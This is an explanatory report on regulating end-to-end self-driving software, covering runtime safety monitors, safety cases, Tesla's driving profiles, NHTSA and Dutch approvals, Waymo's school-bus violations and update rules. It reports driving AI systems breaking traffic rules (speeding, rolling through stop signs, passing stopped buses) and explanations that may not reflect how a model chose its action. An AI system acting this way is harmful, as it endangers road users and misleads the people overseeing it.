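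For stop signs, a search could vary the sign's angle, the glare, how much of the sign branches cover, and the car's approach speed. It would show which conditions make the policy fail, but not how often those conditions occur on the road. Importance sampling can then use the conditions found to estimate a failure rate. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

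### Checking commands while the car drives

A maker can also limit what happens when the policy fails. A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the policy's planned action against explicit rules and may replace that action. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added such a monitor to TFv6, an end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, without changing the model.

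The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule sets a limit on the pedals or the steering. If the model's command is within every limit, the guard passes it on. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the nearest command that meets all the limits.

An inspector can check every part of the guard's calculation. At a red light, for example, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop before the line, √(2 × braking × distance). With 10 metres left and braking of 4 m/s², that is 8.94 metres per second. The guard subtracts the car's actual speed and divides by a scaling constant to get a pedal limit between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). For a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second, and with an assumed constant of 5, the limit is −0.43. The guard therefore brakes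 at 43% if the model outputs any throttle, but leaves the output unchanged if the model is already braking at 60%.

The researchers tested the guard on 100 pairs of short simulated routes with rare hazards. In each pair, the hazard involved familiar objects on one route and unfamiliar ones on the other.

| | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
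| Routes completed cleanly, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes by 10.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%. It did this by making the car slower and more hesitant, and it also caused more routes to run out of time. In the more familiar situations of Bench2Drive, it lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard and those for the guarded version from the researchers' own runs, so small differences between them may not mean much, but the gain on unfamiliar routes is large enough to take seriously.

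The guard's main limitation is that it depends on correct perception. It takes most of its information from TFv6's object detections and map of the scene, so if TFv6 doesn't detect a red light, the guard won't brake for it. Radar partly checks those detections, because it can detect a solid object that the cameras misread. In one test, TFv6 drove towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped it. But radar can't read a traffic light or a stop sign, and the guard has no rule for stop signs.

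A monitor can miss far more violations if it uses the same perception software as the policy. Suppose a policy fails to stop at one sign in 1,000, and a monitor misses one violation in 100. If the two fail independently, the car runs one sign in 100,000. But if half of the policy's failures happen because shared perception software missed the sign, the monitor misses those signs too, and the car runs at least one sign in 2,000. A maker that multiplies the two failure rates in its safety case has to show that the failures are independent.

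The guard also can only restrict the car's commands. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable command and stopped the car. That avoided a collision in the simulation, but on a real road a sudden stop, perhaps partly in the wrong lane, is itself hazardous.

### Should a regulator require a monitor?

There is a good case for using a monitor, because an inspector can read its numerical limits even when the policy has none. The monitor can also record which rule caused each intervention. It is easier to correct than a policy, since changing a limit doesn't require retraining the network.

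However, requiring a monitor does not ensure that it works well. A maker could comply by installing one that rarely intervenes, or one that brakes so often that other drivers run into the car. Guan and colleagues warn that such monitors can hide a planner's weaknesses and leave the car stuck. They also consider it an open question whether the check belongs after the policy or inside its training, where it could improve the policy's decisions but might be harder to certify. A law that settled this now could force makers to keep an outdated design, and would be hard to reconcile with the UN group's technology-neutral mandate.

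A regulator can get most of the benefit of requiring a monitor by setting a stricter performance requirement for rules that are easy to state. It could require that the policy never direct the car across a stop line without stopping once the perception software has detected the stop sign, and test this by feeding the software a clear image of a stop sign. Makers would struggle to show that a policy without a monitor always complies, so most would probably add one, but they could choose the design. The regulator would set a separate requirement, with its own tests, for how often the car fails to detect signs.

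Makers that rely on a monitor should have to disclose how it works in practice. Guan and colleagues want researchers to report what triggers the monitor, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and violations. An authority could ask for the same figures, along with test results for the policy with the monitor switched off. If the policy alone rolls through one stop sign in five, the monitor is the main safeguard, and the authority should examine it as such.

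### The safety case and where to probe it

For the stop-sign requirement, the safety case that the UN regulation demands might contain the following:

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor should probe |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a full stop is right | Traffic law, measured stops | Whether it accepts a stop from which the car can't see the crossing road |
| The training taught the policy to stop | Data selection rules, reward, training log | The number of empty junctions, and how the software detected rolling stops |
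| The policy stops in tests | Simulation and track results for this version | Whether the policy drove the whole approach itself, at junctions new to it |
| Failures are rare enough | Statistical bound or importance sampling | Whether the runs are independent, and the source of each probability |
| A monitor catches most remaining failures | Intervention records, tests with the monitor switched off | Whether policy and monitor share cameras or software |

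The links between the rows deserve the most attention, because different teams usually produce the evidence on either side. The data team may define a stop as any speed below 2 km/h while the test team uses Luo and colleagues' stricter definition. The statistics may describe an earlier version of the policy than the one in the car. Simulation results may also not hold on the road. In Luo and colleagues' pedestrian task, one version of ReCogDrive passed safely in 86% of simulated runs and another in 43%, but on a test track the first passed safely in two of five runs and the second in four of five. Five runs are too few to reverse the ranking, but they justify asking for more track tests.

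Some end-to-end models also produce a written explanation, such as "stopping for the sign". Guan and colleagues caution that an explanation is not enough unless it faithfully reflects how the model chose its action. An assessor can test this by covering the sign. If the car still stops and the explanation still cites the sign, the model's explanations are not evidence of how it chooses its actions.

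An assessor with little time should first ask the maker for the policy's known failures. A maker that has searched hard will have a list of approaches on which the policy didn't stop, with the cause of each failure and a record of what the maker changed. The assessor can pick a few, stage them again with small variations and see whether the car now stops. If the list is empty, the maker most likely did not search hard enough.

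## Driving styles that change after approval

A safety case describes one version of a policy, but the maker can later send new software to the whole fleet, or a user can select a bolder driving setting. Either change may make the car drive differently from the one that passed the tests. An update can also alter what a setting does.

### Tesla's profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads. In earlier versions, American owners could set its maximum speed. In October 2025 Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing Hurry profile. According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the same update gave more assertive profiles higher maximum speeds and changed the scroll wheel's function from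 adjusting the speed setting to switching between profiles.

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's US owner's manual defines the five profiles without giving figures for speed, headway or accepted gaps. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both to a greater degree. Sloth is the default, but the car keeps the driver's last choice for the next trip, even if that was Mad Max.

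An update can also change how a profile drives without changing its name, so approving a profile by name would guarantee little about its behaviour. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Tesla's profiles sometimes change considerably between versions. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. Many want to be able to set their own maximum speed again, partly because they have to pay any speeding fines. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company had no plans to restore that setting.

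### What the US regulator has done

On 24 October 2025, Reuters reported that NHTSA was seeking information from Tesla about its Mad Max driving profile (Shepardson, 2025). Social media posts had claimed that cars using the profile could exceed speed limits. NHTSA said the human behind the wheel remained fully responsible.

NHTSA had already opened a much wider investigation on 7 October, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The opening notice from NHTSA (2025) lists 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involve cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA gathered these reports before Tesla released Mad Max, so they are not evidence about that profile.

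In some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. A supervising driver has little reason to expect that, and NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Correcting the car's behaviour at one junction is weak evidence of how it will behave at others, so an authority should ask for tests at similar junctions that the engineers did not work on.

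In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a request for information, citing 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports. It asks for a timeline of each crash that begins 30 seconds before the first violation, the distance driven with FSD on and off, and every related software change, including any that Tesla may release within 120 days. Tesla has to give the software version for each incident, but NHTSA does not ask which speed profile the driver had selected. The answers may therefore not show whether FSD breaks more rules in bolder profiles.

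NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to supply part of its reply. In early September the investigation was still at its first stage, with no recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site. In March, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

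On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The evidence is thin so far, since the petitioner supplied only three videos. But Tesla could not shift responsibility for a robotaxi's speed to a driver, as it can with Mad Max, because a robotaxi passenger neither drives nor supervises.

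### The rolling-stop recall of 2022

NHTSA has acted against a deliberate driving style before. An earlier version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) on roads with low speed limits if the car detected nobody moving nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

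The recall shows that a regulator can act before anyone is injured when a driving style breaks a clear traffic rule. It is a weaker precedent for acting against aggressive but legal driving, such as merging into small gaps, because no statute sets a numerical minimum for the gap.

Tesla could also end the rolling stops easily, because they were a defined function with a speed threshold. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it published for European approval, now describes FSD's core as a neural network that imitates good human driving. Tesla says safe distances and obedience to traffic rules emerge from that training. If such a network learns to roll through stop signs, there may be no function to switch off. Tesla would then have to retrain the network or add a monitor, and test the car again.

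Stop signs remain a relative weakness. On test routes in six European cities in 2025, safety drivers intervened in about 7% of stop-sign tests (191 of 2,707), compared with less than 1% of junction tests overall. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical. Some may have involved hesitation or poor yielding rather than a rolling stop.

### The version that Europe allowed

FSD did not meet the UN's rules for driver assistance systems, so Tesla applied for exemptions under an EU procedure for new technology. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW granted approval, which is provisionally valid in the Netherlands. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads.

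The version for the Dutch market does not appear to offer the five profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in the manual for that market, describes two speed settings instead. Speed Offset sets the maximum speed at a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and Contextual Max Speed lets the software adjust the maximum based on what it detects. InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* also reports speed settings in place of profiles, citing people who had taken test rides. In Australia, the version that The Driven tried in June 2026 had Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max.

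None of this proves that an authority rejected Mad Max, since Tesla may never have asked to have it approved. RDW stresses that the American and European versions use different software and are not directly comparable, so how a profile behaves in Texas is weak evidence of how it would behave in a Dutch car.

The European version can still exceed the speed limit. Besides offering drivers the offset, Tesla asked for an exemption that would let FSD go above the detected limit to suit surrounding traffic. It supported the request with 708 samples in which the system was speeding. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. This is good evidence that FSD fits in with other speeding drivers, but it doesn't show that speeding is safe. A regulator would also need to know how far above the limit the car went, and on which roads.

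RDW temporarily requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and can impose measures on the company if the data reveal a problem. By the time of RDW's explanation, almost 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This depends on what counts as relevant. In North America, Tesla reports 0.4 minor collisions per million miles with FSD on highways, the lowest rate for any type of road. At that rate, about six minor collisions would be expected over 24 million km. Either the Dutch record is considerably better or RDW does not count some minor collisions. Publishing the definition of "relevant" would show which is true.

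### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars had disrupted traffic. This is a legitimate reason, since the UN and EU rules also forbid unreasonable disruption. Waymo can also cite crash rates far below those of human drivers.

Critics point to traffic violations by Waymo cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. The more serious complaints concern school buses, which American drivers generally may not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported about 20 illegal passes.

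Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software. Some of the violations in Austin happened after the company had tried to fix the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

The more assertive style may not have caused these violations, since a timid car could also pass a bus if it misread the flashing lights or the stop arm. To determine the cause, an investigator would need the number of violations per mile before and after each relevant update, and a record of what the car had detected. Waymo's low crash rate is not enough to settle the question, because a policy can break a rule many times before anyone is hurt.

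Assertive driving is easiest to defend where the law allows a choice, such as which gap to accept on a left turn. The need to keep traffic moving does not justify passing a stopped school bus, because the law requires other traffic to wait.

### Approving an update before release

UN Regulation No. 156, which also applies in the EU, governs vehicle software updates. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing these updates and check whether each one affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the approval authority has to extend the approval or issue a new one before the manufacturer releases the update.

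This works well for something like braking performance, which has a measured value in the approval file, but less well for driving style. Suppose an update shortens a car's median headway from 2.0 to 1.5 seconds. If the approval required only an "appropriate" distance, the maker could argue that the update changed nothing the approval covered. An authority can prevent this by recording the car's headways, accepted gaps and measured effects on other drivers at the time of approval, as a numerical baseline for later versions.

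Because retraining can have side effects, the maker should repeat the whole set of simulated scenarios, not just those that the update was meant to improve. Repeating every physical test is impractical, since RDW's assessment took more than 18 months and new versions of FSD arrive much more often. A reasonable compromise is to run every release through the full set of simulations, with some scenarios drawn at random, and to repeat track tests when the results change noticeably.

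The United States has no such approval step, and manufacturers usually fix a faulty update by issuing another. In April 2026, for example, NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars remotely, after Tesla had changed the software. Updates can correct a fault across a fleet quickly, but other road users are exposed to the new driving style before any authority has assessed it.

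### Reports, sanctions and notices

The UN's new regulation for automated driving systems requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences. These reports are useful for crashes and near misses, but they could easily fail to show a gradual increase in aggressiveness, because a car that makes a thousand drivers brake a little harder may cause no reportable event. Periodic reports should therefore cover ordinary driving as well as incidents.

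Great Britain's Act combines a yearly assessment of the whole fleet with sanctions against individual companies. The government can order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. These graded powers suit driving style. If an update made a car merge too closely, the government could require the company to restore the earlier behaviour without taking every vehicle off the road. A yearly assessment alone would be too slow, since a fleet may receive many updates within a year.

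California has dealt with the problem police had in San Bruno. Since July 2026, an officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic rule has been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permits, but it is not a fine.

The notices give the state an independent source of evidence, but an officer has to be there to issue one, and cannot do so for driving that is pushy but legal. They will also be slow to reveal a change in style. Suppose a fleet receives 20 notices over 10 million miles with one software version and 32 over the same distance with the next. Even if the two versions drive identically, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Differences in policing could also produce it.

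### What a rule on style changes could contain

No current regulation defines how large a change in driving style needs approval. The thresholds below are therefore a proposal, not law. They use measures from the earlier sections and would apply separately to each type of road:

| Quantity | Notify the authority | Test again before release |
|---|---|---|
| Median headway | Shift of 5% either way | Shift of 10% either way |
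| Following time below 0.6 s | Rise of a quarter | Rise of half, or above 1% |
| Merges and turns that make others brake harder than 3 m/s² | Rise of a quarter | Rise of half, or above 1 in 1,000 |
| Distance driven above the speed limit | Any clear rise | Any new situation in which the software may speed |
| Approaches to stop signs without a full stop | Any clear rise | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Needless stops in a traffic lane | Rise of a quarter | Rise of half |

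The last row and the limits on longer headways guard against excessive caution.

Each version has to be compared with the one the authority last tested, not just with its predecessor. Otherwise a maker could shorten the median headway by 4% in each of ten updates, reducing it from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds without ever reaching the 5% threshold.

An authority can detect smaller changes in common behaviours than in rare ones. If headway averages 2.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, it needs about 310 independent stretches of following from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A small part of the fleet could supply them in a day or two.

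Changes in rare behaviour take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 hard-braking events per 1,000 merges, with the same reliability, takes about 62,000 merges with each version. If each car merges 20 times a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs three days, but a trial release to 50 cars needs two months. The maker should look for rare effects in simulation first, then use the trial release to check that the common quantities match the simulation.

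Manufacturers could fairly object that notification and testing would delay urgent safety fixes. If engineers discover that a car runs a particular kind of red light, the correction shouldn't have to wait a month. The rule could let a manufacturer release an urgent fix immediately if it notifies the authority the same day and completes the tests soon afterwards. Manufacturers should still have to test a version they call more cautious, since a car that brakes more often may also brake when it shouldn't.

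### Who may choose a bolder profile

People such as cyclists and other drivers would bear much of the risk from a bolder profile but have no say in choosing it, which is another reason to hold every profile to the same limits. A robotaxi passenger could still choose gentler acceleration or a longer following distance within those limits. The authority would have to test the boldest profile as thoroughly as the default, and check whether the most timid one obstructs traffic.

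Driver assistance systems are harder to regulate in this way, because the driver is legally responsible and can speed without the system's help. But choosing a profile once is different from deciding to speed on a particular road. A regulator could require the car to return to a moderate profile at the start of each trip and to stay within the speed limit unless the driver deliberately raises the maximum. Speed and style should also be separate settings, so someone who wants quicker lane changes does not have to accept a higher top speed.

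One argument against banning bolder profiles altogether is that a profile few drivers can tolerate may be less safe in practice than a slightly bolder one that they leave alone. Owners told IT之家 that they often switch FSD off because its speed doesn't suit them. Others may press the accelerator while FSD is engaged, and Tesla warns in the Dutch-market manual that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles. Makers can test this argument by measuring how often drivers override each profile, and the authority should ask for the results.

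### What a fleet should log

To connect a complaint with a driving style, an investigator needs to know which software and settings were active at the time. For every trip, the car should record the software version, the selected profile and any change to either. For every violation, hard-braking event or intervention by a monitor, it should also keep:

- the speed limit, signals and other road users that the car detected
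- the path it planned and the commands it sent
- its distance to others and how hard they braked
- any warning to a driver, and what the driver did next.

The 30 seconds NHTSA asked Tesla for would be a sensible minimum to keep before each event. That is usually long enough to show whether the car created the danger itself, for example by approaching a junction too fast. Ordinary driving needs much less detail, so the maker can store summary statistics, such as the number of merges and the distribution of headways, without recording everywhere the owner went.

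The authority would need the distance driven with each version and profile, as well as incident logs. If the Mad Max profile accounts for 10% of violations, that is a problem when people use it for 2% of their miles, but not when they use it for 20%.

Makers should record the software version and driving profile with every event, in a common format, from the first day. Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA partly because it had to review about 8,313 records by hand, according to 新浪网. With those details recorded, much of that work would be a database search, which an authority could repeat after each update.
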